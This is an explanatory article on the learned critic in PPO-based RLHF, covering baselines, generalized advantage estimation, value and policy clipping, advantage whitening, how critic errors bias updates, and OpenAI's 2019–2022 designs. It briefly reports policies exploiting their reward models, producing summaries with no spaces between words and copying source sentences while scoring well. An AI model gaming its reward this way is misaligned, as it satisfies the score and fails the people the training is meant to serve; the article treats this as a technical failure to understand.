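# The learned critic in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it works, what it costs and how it fails

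## The models in PPO-based RLHF and the critic's place among them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write responses that people prefer. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the internet, but the most likely continuation of a question is often a poor answer. RLHF adds a score, learned from people's comparisons of responses, and adjusts the model so that its responses score higher. The best-known version makes these adjustments with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the model. PPO usually needs a second network alongside the language model, called the critic or value model, which predicts at each token of a partial response how much reward is still to come.

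The critic's predictions let the training algorithm tell whether a response went better or worse than expected, but the critic does not write any of the response. Whether this help justifies a second large network is unsettled. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a turning point for training on reasoning tasks. GRPO, a method from 2024, has no critic and compares several responses to the same prompt.

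### The three steps of RLHF

Most accounts of RLHF follow the three-step outline in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which built on earlier OpenAI work on summarization.

The process begins with supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them.

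The reward model comes next. The fine-tuned model writes several responses to the same prompt, people mark which they prefer, and the reward model, a separate network, learns to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The wider the gap between the numbers for two responses, the more confidently the reward model predicts that people would prefer the one with the higher number.

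Reinforcement learning is the last step. The fine-tuned model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains, the reward model replaces human raters in this step because people could not supply enough ratings before every update.

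### What the reward consists of

A reward model trained on a limited set of human comparisons can give high scores to text that no person would like. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces OpenAI's work on summarizing Reddit posts. Two training runs of their smallest model, with one billion parameters, ended with high reward but produced summaries whose words ran together without spaces. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

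The usual guard is a penalty for drift. Before reinforcement learning starts, engineers set aside a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the reference model. The reward for a response is then:

*reward = score − β × (log-probability of the response under the policy − log-probability of the response under the reference model)*

The policy is the language model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the bracket over many responses gives the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so the deduction is called the KL penalty. The penalty does not always keep the divergence small. In Huang and colleagues' two bad runs, the divergence reached about 50 and 85. With β at 0.05, this took roughly 2.5 and 4.25 points off the reward, but the score rose by more than that.

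The two parts of the reward, the KL penalty and the reward model's score, arrive at different times. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the penalty splits into one term per token. The reward model needs the finished response, so its score comes only at the end. In the standard arrangement, which Ivison, Wang and colleagues write out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), every token receives its own KL penalty and the last token also receives the whole score. *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models* (2024) calls the score a sparse reward and the penalty a dense one.

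The score and the KL terms also differ greatly in size. Huang and colleagues plot the reward at each token of one summary. The end-of-text marker receives a score of 4.50, and the other tokens receive only KL terms. With β at 0.05, the KL term lowers the reward by about 0.035 for a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.25 under the reference model. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does, the KL term changes sign and slightly raises the reward, so it is a penalty only on average.

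The reward model learned to score text only at an end marker, so its score isn't valid for a response that reaches the length limit without one. Implementations therefore give such responses a fixed low score, −1 in Huang and colleagues' code and −10 in Ivison and colleagues'.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

To use per-token rewards, PPO treats each token of a response as a separate decision. The state is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action is the next token. Appending that token gives the next state, and this repeats until the model generates the end marker.

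Unlike in a board game, where an opponent also moves, the state and the chosen token completely determine the next state, as Shen and colleagues point out. With a frozen reward model, all uncertainty about how a half-written response will score comes from the policy's later choices, so when the critic predicts that score, it is predicting how the policy will finish the response.

*From r to Q* (2024) contrasts the token-level view with a coarser one that treats the entire response as a single action. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a one-action problem a bandit, and Ouyang and colleagues use that word for their own setup, although they apply the KL penalty at each token and train a critic. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats both descriptions as legitimate. The critic belongs to the token-level description, because a response treated as a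 single action has no intermediate points at which to make a prediction.

### The four models

Reinforcement learning with PPO thus involves four models, two of which change as training goes on.

| Model | Takes in | Gives out | During reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (actor) | Prompt and tokens so far | A probability for every possible next token | Trained |
| Reference model | Prompt and tokens so far | The same kind of probabilities, for the KL penalty | Frozen |
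| Reward model | Prompt and finished response | One score | Frozen |
| Critic (value model) | Prompt and tokens so far | The reward still to come under the present policy | Trained |

The policy and the reference model usually begin as identical copies, so the KL penalty starts at zero and grows only as the policy moves away from the reference model. The reward model and the critic are generally language models too, with the layer that produces next-token probabilities replaced by one that produces a single number. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that in many implementations the critic and the policy share one network body, with a separate output layer for each.

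For math problems with known answers, a program can check the result, and this verifiable reward replaces the reward model. Lambert adds that many such setups switch off the KL penalty, which removes the need for a reference model. PPO then runs with only the policy and the critic.

### One prompt through one iteration

Huang and colleagues' paper includes a Reddit post by a 22-year-old who has moved in with a partner of five years and developed feelings for a friend. The prompt contains the post and ends with "TL;DR:", which cues a summary.

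The policy generates a summary one token at a time, sampling each token from its probabilities. The reward model takes the post and the finished summary and returns a score. For this post, a reward model with 6.9 billion parameters gave 2.87 to the summary from a PPO-trained policy, −3.42 to the one from a model with only supervised fine-tuning, and −1.66 to the human-written reference summary. The score reflects what the reward model has learned, so even a human-written summary can score low. The policy and the reference model each supply a log-probability for every token of the summary, and the differences, multiplied by β, become the KL deductions. The critic takes the same text and outputs a prediction at every token.

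For each token, the algorithm now has the critic's prediction and a record of the rewards that followed. From these it computes an advantage, usually with a technique called generalized advantage estimation, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers it for tokens with negative ones, while limiting the size of each step. A separate update moves the critic's predictions closer to the rewards that followed. The reward model and the reference model do not change.

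In practice, PPO runs these steps on a batch of prompts at once. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 responses and made four passes over each batch. Ivison and colleagues, who trained their reward models on largely machine-generated preference data, used batches of 64 and made one pass. Shen and colleagues explain that the rewards and advantages normally stay fixed across multiple passes. The updated policy then writes responses to the next batch of prompts.

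### The reward model and the critic

The critic, which readers new to RLHF often mistake for a second reward model, predicts the score that the policy's unfinished response will end up with. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the reward model gives 2 to a response that names Canberra and −3 to one that names Sydney. The policy has so far written only "The capital of Australia is", so the reward model has no finished response to score. If the policy goes on to write "Canberra" nine times in ten and "Sydney" otherwise, the critic should predict 1.5, leaving aside the small KL terms. Earlier in training, when the policy wrote "Canberra" only half the time, the right prediction for the same five words was −0.5, even though the reward model scored finished answers the same way.

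The reward model can stay frozen, but the critic has to keep training because the policy it makes predictions about keeps changing. Predictions that were good for an earlier policy may be wrong for the current one. A flaw in the reward model changes what the policy is trained to do, as with the summaries that had no spaces, whereas a flaw in the critic makes the estimate of how surprising an outcome was wrong, so credit or blame can go to the wrong tokens.

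The critic is easy to confuse with the reward model. Both networks usually have the same architecture and output numbers on the same scale, and in many implementations, including InstructGPT, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Huang and colleagues even describe the trained critic as "effectively acting as a per-token RM" (reward model). The phrase describes the form of the critic's output better than its meaning. A reward model does produce a number at every token if someone reads it there, but the numbers at earlier tokens are not predictions of the final score, because the reward model was never trained on its output at those positions. For one summary with a final score of 0.65, the values the paper prints for earlier tokens lie between −7.04 and 0.24, and Huang and colleagues found that such values were almost always negative in every case they examined. A critic copied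 from the reward model starts with these meaningless values and has to learn to make real predictions.

### Why an update needs a baseline

Training on the score alone would make each response more likely in proportion to its reward, but rewards have no natural zero, so an update could reinforce a bad response. For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, a good one with a reward of 6 and a bad one with a reward of 4, and the policy might write each half the time. Both rewards are positive, so the update reinforces whichever answer the policy samples. Over many samples, the good answer still becomes more likely, because it is reinforced more strongly and the probabilities must sum to one. But a batch may hold only one response to each prompt, as in Ivison and colleagues' default setup, and if that response is the bad one, the update makes it more likely.

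Subtracting the average, 5, gives the good answer +1 and the bad one −1, so each sample now pushes the model in the right direction. The number subtracted is called the baseline, and the difference is called the advantage. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage makes an action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves its probability unchanged. A suitable baseline makes updates less noisy without changing their average direction, a result proved in policy gradient theory.

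Using the same constant baseline for all prompts helps only a little. Huang and colleagues shift their reward model so that human-written summaries score zero on average, but if a post is easy to summarize and every attempt scores between 2 and 4, the update still reinforces all of them. The baseline has to depend on the prompt. Critic-free methods get such a baseline by sampling several responses to the same prompt and averaging their scores. Every token in a response then typically receives the same advantage.

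The critic's baseline can change within a response. In the Australian example, it is 1.5 after "The capital of Australia is". If the next token is "Sydney", an accurate critic's prediction drops by 4.5 points to −3. Because this drop occurs at the token that caused it, training need not penalize the harmless words before it.

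## How the critic's predictions become a training signal

To learn from a drop like the one at "Sydney", PPO has to turn the critic's predictions into a change in the policy's weights. The mathematics for this predates RLHF for language models. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced a way to compute the advantages, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to update the policy with them. Both papers report experiments on simulated robots, and the 2017 paper also covers Atari games. The rewards came from movement formulas or game scores, not human preferences.

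### The policy gradient

A state *s* is the prompt and the tokens so far, *a* is the next token, and π(a | s) is that token's probability under the policy. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is each possible response's probability times its reward, summed over all possible responses. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises this sum fastest.

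Nobody can add up every possible response, but an identity from calculus turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate: the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. With this substitution, which Lambert works through line by line, the gradient becomes

*E[ R × ∇ log p(response) ]*

where E means the average over responses that the policy writes, R is a response's reward and ∇ stands for "gradient of". As with the KL penalty, the logarithm splits into one term per token:

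*E[ R × ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + R × ∇ log π(a₂ | s₂) + … ]*

This is the policy gradient. Each ∇ log π is the direction that makes one sampled token more likely, and R scales the step in that direction. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so replacing R with the return Gₜ, the sum of the rewards from token t onward, leaves the average gradient unchanged. With a single reward at the end and no KL penalty, Gₜ equals R at every token.

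### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Now subtract a baseline b(s) from the return. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens, but not on the token that the policy is about to sample. The subtraction changes the average update at state s by the average of b(s) × ∇ log π(a | s), and that average is zero:

*Σ π(a | s) b(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = b(s) Σ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0*

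The sums run over all possible next tokens. The first equality uses the identity for log p in reverse, and the last two hold because the probabilities add up to one and the gradient of a constant is zero. Schulman and colleagues prove the result for general reinforcement learning in the 2015 paper, and Cai (2025) writes it out for language-model tokens in *One Framework to Rule Them All*.

The proof does not require b to be accurate. Even an untrained network could serve as the baseline without changing the average update, provided its output depended only on the state. The accuracy of b affects how noisy the updates are.

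The earlier policy writes a good answer with reward 6 half the time and a bad one with reward 4 otherwise. If a single weight sets these odds through a softmax, ∇ log π is 0.5 for the good answer and −0.5 for the bad one. Without a baseline, a sample contributes either 6 × 0.5 = 3 or 4 × −0.5 = −2 to the gradient estimate, which averages 0.5 with a variance of 6.25. With a baseline of 5, every sample contributes 0.5, so the average is the same and the variance is zero.

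Subtracting a baseline does not always reduce the variance. When the policy writes "Canberra" nine times in ten, for a score of 2, and "Sydney" otherwise, for −3, the gradients of the two log-probabilities are 0.1 and −0.9. The average contribution is 0.45 with or without a baseline. Subtracting the correct value, 1.5, raises the variance from about 0.56 to 1.44, because it enlarges the contribution of the rare token, which already has a large gradient. If the reward model gave both answers 100 points more, the variance would be about 856 without a baseline but still 1.44 with the correct one. The baseline therefore reliably protects against an arbitrary offset in the scores, and it usually reduces the variance even when there is no offset. In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues say that weighting each token by its true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

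### From predictions to advantages

The true value of a state is the expected return when the current policy carries on from there. A token's true advantage is the expected return after choosing that token, minus the true value of the state before it. The critic's prediction V(s) is an estimate of the true value. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage compares the critic's predictions on either side of it:

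*δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)*

Here rₜ is the token's own reward, V(sₜ) is the prediction before the token and V(sₜ₊₁) is the prediction after it. Once the response has ended, V is zero. This quantity, called the temporal-difference error or prediction error, is positive when the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old one.

In robotics, the same action can lead to different states, so even with a perfect critic, δₜ equals the true advantage only on average. In text generation, the token determines the next state, so with a perfect critic, δₜ equals the true advantage exactly. But a trained critic is imperfect, and any error in V(sₜ₊₁) directly affects δₜ.

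The alternative is to wait for more of the actual rewards before relying on the critic. A two-step estimate adds up two rewards and then uses the critic's prediction at sₜ₊₂, a three-step estimate uses the prediction at sₜ₊₃, and so on until only observed rewards remain. All of them subtract V(sₜ). Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of these estimates, in which each weight is λ times the one before, and the average simplifies to

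*Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …*

A program can compute the advantages in one pass from the last token to the first, because Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁. The general formula also contains a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards. Lambert notes that RLHF for language models sets γ to 1, so it drops out.

At λ = 0, the advantage is δₜ alone. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, each appearing once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and what remains is

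*Aₜ = Gₜ − V(sₜ)*

which is the return minus a baseline. This estimate is unbiased however poor the critic is, but it includes the luck of everything the policy wrote after token t. Lower values of λ remove some of that luck and introduce some of the critic's error.

In Schulman and colleagues' 2015 experiments on robots, intermediate values of λ worked best. A policy balancing a pole on a cart learned fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98, and a two-legged walker did best between 0.96 and 0.99. Setting λ to 0 led to too much bias and poor performance. For a robot learning to stand up, though, 0.96 and 1 gave roughly the same result.

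RLHF inherited a value from this range, 0.95. Huang and colleagues used it to train summarizers against a reward model learned from human preferences. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) call it the typical setting. They point out that it comes from environments where rewards accumulate over many steps and make returns noisy, whereas a language model usually gets one score at the end. Their experiments used competition mathematics, with a program checking the answers.

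### A four-token example

Suppose a response has four tokens, a final reward of 1 and no KL penalty. The critic predicts 0.2 before the first token, then 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 before the next three.

| Token | Reward | Critic's prediction before the token | δ (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.566 | 0.6 |
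| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

For the last token, δ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. At λ = 0.95, the third token's advantage is its own δ of 0.3 plus 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.49. The advantages of the earlier tokens are calculated the same way, working backward.

The weighted average also gives 0.737 for the first token. The one-step estimate is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the two-step, three-step and full-return estimates are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. Their weights are 0.05, 0.0475, about 0.045 and about 0.857. The last weight is what remains after the others, 0.95³, so the actual outcome contributes most of the average here. Over thousands of tokens, its weight would shrink to almost nothing.

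If the critic's four predictions were exactly right, the correct credit for the first token would be 0.2, since it raised the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.4. At λ = 1 it receives 0.8. The extra 0.6 comes from the good tokens that happened to follow. This luck averages out over many responses that start with the same token, but not in a single batch, which is the reason to use a lower λ.

### How the critic learns

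The critic trains on the same responses. For each state it needs a target, a number that its prediction should move toward, and the usual target is the advantage plus the critic's old prediction. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, write the standard loss as the average over all tokens of

*(V(sₜ) − targetₜ)²*

The target stays fixed while V changes. At λ = 1, the target is the return, so all four states in the example have a target of 1. The squared errors are 0.64, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.04, and the loss is their average, 0.3225. At λ = 0.95, the targets are about 0.937, 0.966, 0.99 and 1, because the first three include some of the critic's own predictions for later states, which is called bootstrapping.

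Every state in a successful response gets the target 1, even though the states' true values differ. The critic can still learn different values because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the targets. This is how it can arrive at 1.5 in the Australian example, although no single response has that target. A long partial response almost never occurs twice, so the critic has to form its average from similar states rather than from repeated visits to the same one.

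In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues tried both kinds of target and noticed no difference in performance. Yuan and colleagues argue that the bootstrapped target is less stable for language models because the target changes with the critic's own predictions. They use λ = 1 for the critic even when the policy's advantages use λ = 0.95.

PPO computes advantages before training the critic on the current batch. The 2015 paper describes an extreme case in which the critic trains first and fits the batch so closely that every δ becomes zero. All advantages would then be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Training the critic first would also break an assumption of the baseline proof, because a critic trained on a response's outcome is no longer independent of the tokens that produced it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends treating advantages as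 constants during the policy update, so that the policy's loss doesn't send gradients into the critic.

When the policy and the critic share a network, each optimizer step updates both. The 2017 paper multiplies the critic's loss by a coefficient and subtracts it from the policy's objective. Huang and colleagues set this coefficient to 0.1. If it were high, errors in predicting reward could change features that the policy needs for writing.

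### Value-loss clipping

Many implementations limit how far the critic moves on one batch. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found the following loss in OpenAI's PPO code, although the PPO paper describes only the plain squared error:

*max[ (V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)² ]*

The clip function limits V to within ε of the old prediction. Suppose the old prediction was 0.5, the target is 1 and ε is 0.2. If training has raised V to 0.8, the plain squared error is 0.04 and the clipped one, measured from 0.7, is 0.09. The loss uses the larger error, which doesn't change with V, so the gradient is zero and the critic stops learning from this example. If V has instead fallen to 0.2, the plain error of 0.64 is larger, and the gradient pulls V back up. Clipping therefore blocks an update only when V has already moved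 more than ε toward the target.

Value clipping resembles a constraint in the 2015 paper, which kept each new critic close to the previous one to avoid overfitting to the latest batch. But the evidence that it helps is poor. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robot tasks and found that value clipping hurt performance at every threshold they tried. Engstrom and colleagues, also using simulated robots, tested every combination of value clipping and three other code details, and found that the other three were necessary for the highest reward.

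Even so, the technique carried over to RLHF. Huang and colleagues use it with ε = 0.2, and Lambert includes it as an option in his example code. It calls for caution, partly because the critic's ε is in units of reward. A limit of 0.2 is a fifth of the range when rewards are 0 or 1, but a reward model's scores may run from −3 to 3. A critic that starts 4 points off and moves about 0.2 per batch then needs about twenty batches to correct the error, and the policy keeps learning from its predictions in the meantime.

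### PPO's clipped objective

The policy gradient is valid for responses that the current policy wrote. After one update, the batch comes from a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for this with a probability ratio:

*ρₜ = π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)*

Maximizing ρₜAₜ on its own would push the ratio as far as the weights allow, on the strength of one batch. The 2017 paper therefore maximizes the average over tokens of

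*min[ ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aₜ ]*

with ε at, for example, 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it. The range is then 0.08 to 0.12.

| Advantage | New probability | ρA | Clipped term | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No further push |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Push upward continues |
| −0.5 | 0.07 | −0.35 | −0.40 | No further push |
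| −0.5 | 0.13 | −0.65 | −0.60 | Push downward continues |

PPO takes the smaller of the two terms. When the probability has moved far enough in the intended direction, the smaller term is constant, so the token stops contributing to the update. When the probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates to other tokens, the smaller term is ρA, so the update still corrects it. Schulman and colleagues call this a pessimistic bound because it leaves out a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

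The 2017 paper tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very bad result on one task. Another way to limit the step, penalizing the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged 0.74 at best. RLHF's KL penalty instead compares the policy with the frozen reference model.

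Clipping limits policy updates less than it appears to. Every ratio starts at 1, so the first gradient step on a batch is an ordinary policy gradient step, and only the learning rate limits its size. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios in their robot runs regularly exceeded the limit. Lambert reports that one to four gradient steps per batch is common, and with a single step clipping has no effect. Huang and colleagues turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because otherwise the ratios differ from 1 before the policy has changed.

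Clipping limits the size of a token's update but does not correct its direction. If an error in the critic gives a token's advantage the wrong sign, PPO still moves the token's probability the wrong way, and may do so again on the next batch.

### Advantage whitening

Many implementations also whiten the advantages before the update by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this to keep the size of the policy gradient stable, since doubling every score would otherwise double the gradient.

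If the four tokens in the example were the whole batch, their advantages at λ = 1 would have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of about 0.217. Whitening would turn 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 into about 1.27, 0.35, −0.12 and −1.50. PPO would then make the two tokens with negative advantages less likely, even though the response succeeded. A real batch contains many responses, including some failures, and its mean is usually much closer to zero. The mean then acts as another baseline shared by every token. It depends slightly on each token's own advantage, but the effect is negligible in a large batch.

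Whitening the advantages seems to matter less than its near-universal use suggests. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference in their robot experiments. Huang and colleagues apply it in their preference-based setup, following OpenAI's early code. That code could also whiten the rewards, dividing by their standard deviation but leaving the mean in place. Huang and colleagues tested this option and found that it made the summaries shorter.

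### How an error in the critic spreads

Return to the four tokens and suppose that the critic wrongly predicts 0.9 before the third token, not 0.5. Everything else stays the same.

| Token | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (no change) | 0.737 → 0.756 | 0.2 (no change) |
| 2 | 0.6 (no change) | 0.566 → 0.586 | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.49 → 0.09 | 0.3 → −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 (no change) | 0.2 (no change) | 0.2 (no change) |

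At every λ, the third token's advantage falls by 0.4, because the critic's prediction just before that token was too high. The effect on earlier tokens depends on λ. At λ = 1, their advantages don't change. At λ = 0, the second token gets the full 0.4 as undeserved credit, because it appears to have led to an excellent position. At λ = 0.95, the second token gets 0.02 and the first gets 0.019.

The general rule follows from the definition of δ. Let eₜ be the critic's error at state sₜ, positive when the prediction is too high. The errors change δₜ by eₜ₊₁ − eₜ, so they change the advantage by

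*(eₜ₊₁ − eₜ) + λ(eₜ₊₂ − eₜ₊₁) + λ²(eₜ₊₃ − eₜ₊₂) + …*

In this sum, eₜ appears once, with a minus sign. The next error, eₜ₊₁, appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −λ, which leaves 1 − λ. For eₜ₊₂ the weights are λ and −λ², which leaves λ(1 − λ). Collecting the terms gives

*change in Aₜ = −eₜ + (1 − λ)(eₜ₊₁ + λeₜ₊₂ + λ²eₜ₊₃ + …)*

The series stops at the last token, because the value after the end is zero by definition and the critic cannot get it wrong.

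The term −eₜ depends only on the state before the token, so by the baseline proof it leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise. The remaining terms depend on states after the token, and therefore on which token the policy chose. The baseline proof does not cover them, and they can bias the update unless λ = 1, where their weight is zero.

Yuan and colleagues argue instead that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages, at any λ, without adding bias. Their derivation correctly removes the prediction at the current state, but the multi-step returns in its final line still contain the critic's predictions for later states. The claim holds for λ = 1, but for the 0.95 that they suggest for the policy, it holds only if those later predictions are accurate. This agrees with the 2015 paper's statement that λ below 1 adds bias when the value function is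 inaccurate.

### When a bad critic misdirects learning

At λ = 1, then, a bad critic makes the policy gradient noisier without changing its average. In the example with rewards of 6 and 4, raising the baseline from 5 to 105 leaves the average contribution at 0.5 but increases the variance to 2,500, compared with 6.25 with no baseline. A policy trained on a few hundred responses per batch might learn very little from such noisy updates. With PPO, a bad critic may also change the average gradient after the first step on a batch, because whether clipping stops a token's update depends on the sign of its advantage, and a wrong baseline can change that sign.

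When λ is below 1, the critic's errors bias training if they differ between the policy's options. Suppose the policy is choosing between two words that lead to equally good responses. If the critic overrates the continuations of both words by the same amount, both advantages rise equally and neither word is favored. If it overrates only what follows the first word, that word's advantage is too high, and PPO makes the word more likely. Working with programmatically checked mathematics, Li and colleagues found critics that made this kind of error by missing sharp changes in value within a response.

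How long the error lasts matters as much as its size. With λ = 0.95, a critic that is 0.4 too high only at the state right after a word gives that word 0.02 of extra credit. If the critic stays 0.4 too high for the next 20 tokens, the extra credit is about 0.26, and after 100 tokens it is almost the full 0.4. A λ close to 1 therefore protects against brief errors but does little against errors that last a whole paragraph.

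Even a uniform error in the critic's predictions can favour one option when the options differ in length. If the predictions are all too high by the same amount, a token that continues the response gets credit from the overrated states that follow, while an end marker gets none, so the policy learns to write more. If they are all too low, the policy learns to stop early. At λ = 1, the error shifts every advantage by the same amount, so it no longer favours either option, and whitening removes it altogether.

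More data does not correct such a bias. Schulman and colleagues warn that with unlimited samples, bias can still stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even locally optimal. A more accurate critic corrects the bias. Setting λ to 1 also corrects it but adds noise.

An error in the reward model, by contrast, changes the goal of training. Suppose the four-token response deserved a reward of 0, but the reward model gave it 1. At λ = 1, the advantages should be −0.2, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.8, but they are instead 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, so PPO reinforces all four tokens when it should discourage them. If the reward model makes the same mistake on similar responses, no choice of λ helps, and a better critic only predicts the mistaken score more accurately.

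The difference follows from the algebra of GAE. Each δ adds the critic's next prediction to the reward and subtracts the current one. Over a whole response at λ = 1, all the predictions cancel except the one for the prompt. The 2015 paper connects this with reward shaping, an older result that adding such differences to the rewards does not change which policy is best. No later term cancels an error in the reward model. Scoring answers with a program instead of a reward model can remove many such errors, but the critic's errors remain, as does their effect at any λ below 1.

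## How InstructGPT and its forerunners set the recipe

The harm a critic's errors do depends on choices such as the value of λ, the critic's size and its starting weights. In RLHF for language models, these choices go back largely to three OpenAI papers from 2019, 2020 and 2022, which all trained models against reward models learned from human comparisons. In 2019 the critic was an extra output layer on the policy. In 2020 it became a separate network as large as the policy. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI used one size of critic for policies of three sizes, the largest 29 times as large as the critic.

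### 2019: a critic inside the policy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on two kinds of task. In one, the model continued a passage from a book with 24 tokens of cheerful or vividly descriptive text. In the other, it summarized a news article or a Reddit post in up to 75 tokens. Labelers chose the best of four outputs, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.

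For the reinforcement learning step, the team used the PPO code in Baselines, OpenAI's general reinforcement learning library. They report using 2 million responses, no discounting and four passes over each batch, and they left most other settings at the library's defaults. The paper therefore gives no value for λ, and the team used defaults meant for other problems on text.

Ziegler and colleagues (2019) do not state whether the policy and the critic shared parameters, but later work makes clear that they did. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) say that the 2019 design used a shared network. Huang and colleagues, who studied the code OpenAI released with the 2019 paper, refer to the "policy's value head", a small output layer on the policy's network.

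The reward model, by contrast, had its own network. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine it with the policy, hoping to save computation and make the reward model harder to exploit, but without success. They had at most 60,000 human labels and 2 million policy responses, or about 33 responses per label. To keep the reward model accurate in a shared network, they would have had to train it on the same labels many times, and it would have overfitted. The critic has no such shortage of data because it learns from the same responses as the policy, so this failure gave them no reason to separate the critic as well.

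In their main summarization runs, the rewards the critic had to predict also changed during training. Labelers kept comparing new summaries, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times, each time from a fresh start. They rescaled its outputs to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the original model, so the range of scores stayed roughly constant. But two reward models with the same range can still score a particular summary differently, so a prediction that was right before retraining could be wrong afterward, even if the policy had not changed.

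The continuation tasks went well with only 5,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the trained model's cheerful text to the original model's 88% of the time, and its descriptive text 86% of the time. The summarizers mostly learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the human data, because labelers could quickly check whether a summary was copied and may have used that as a shortcut for judging accuracy. If so, better predictions from the critic would only have helped the policy learn to copy.

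The researchers also tested how well PPO optimizes a reward without using human preferences. A smaller model with 124 million parameters wrote continuations, and a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews scored them. Because the reward function was known, the researchers could estimate the highest average reward any policy could reach at a given KL divergence from the original model. After 2 million continuations PPO was still well short of this limit, but longer training closed most of the gap. PPO with a shared critic could thus get close to the best possible result on 24-token texts. The test does not show how much the critic contributed, or whether a better one would have sped up training.

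### 2020: a critic with its own network

Stiennon and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They collected a large batch of comparisons, trained the reward model on them and then kept it fixed while PPO trained the policy, rather than updating it during the run as earlier work had done.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" gave the critic its own Transformer, which shared no parameters with the policy and started as a copy of the reward model. The policy, critic and reward model were all the same size. Starting from the reward model makes sense when that model is fixed, because the critic has to predict its scores for the whole run.

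"Learning to summarize from human feedback" says that it separates the networks because updates to the critic could otherwise partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. At that point the policy can already write decent summaries, but a new value head makes arbitrary predictions, so its errors are large. In a shared network, giving the critic's loss a small weight limits the damage but also slows the critic's learning. Separate networks avoid this trade-off but use more memory.

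In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues compared using a single network for both the policy and the critic, as in the 2019 work, with using separate networks. The separate networks obtained clearly higher reward.

The result supports the new design but does not confirm the explanation for it. A separate critic adds billions of trainable parameters and, unlike a shared network, can be initialized from the reward model. The appendix mentions this initialization but does not make clear whether the critic in the comparison used it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a larger critic or a better starting point rather than from protecting the policy. Later researchers tested the effect of the starting point separately.

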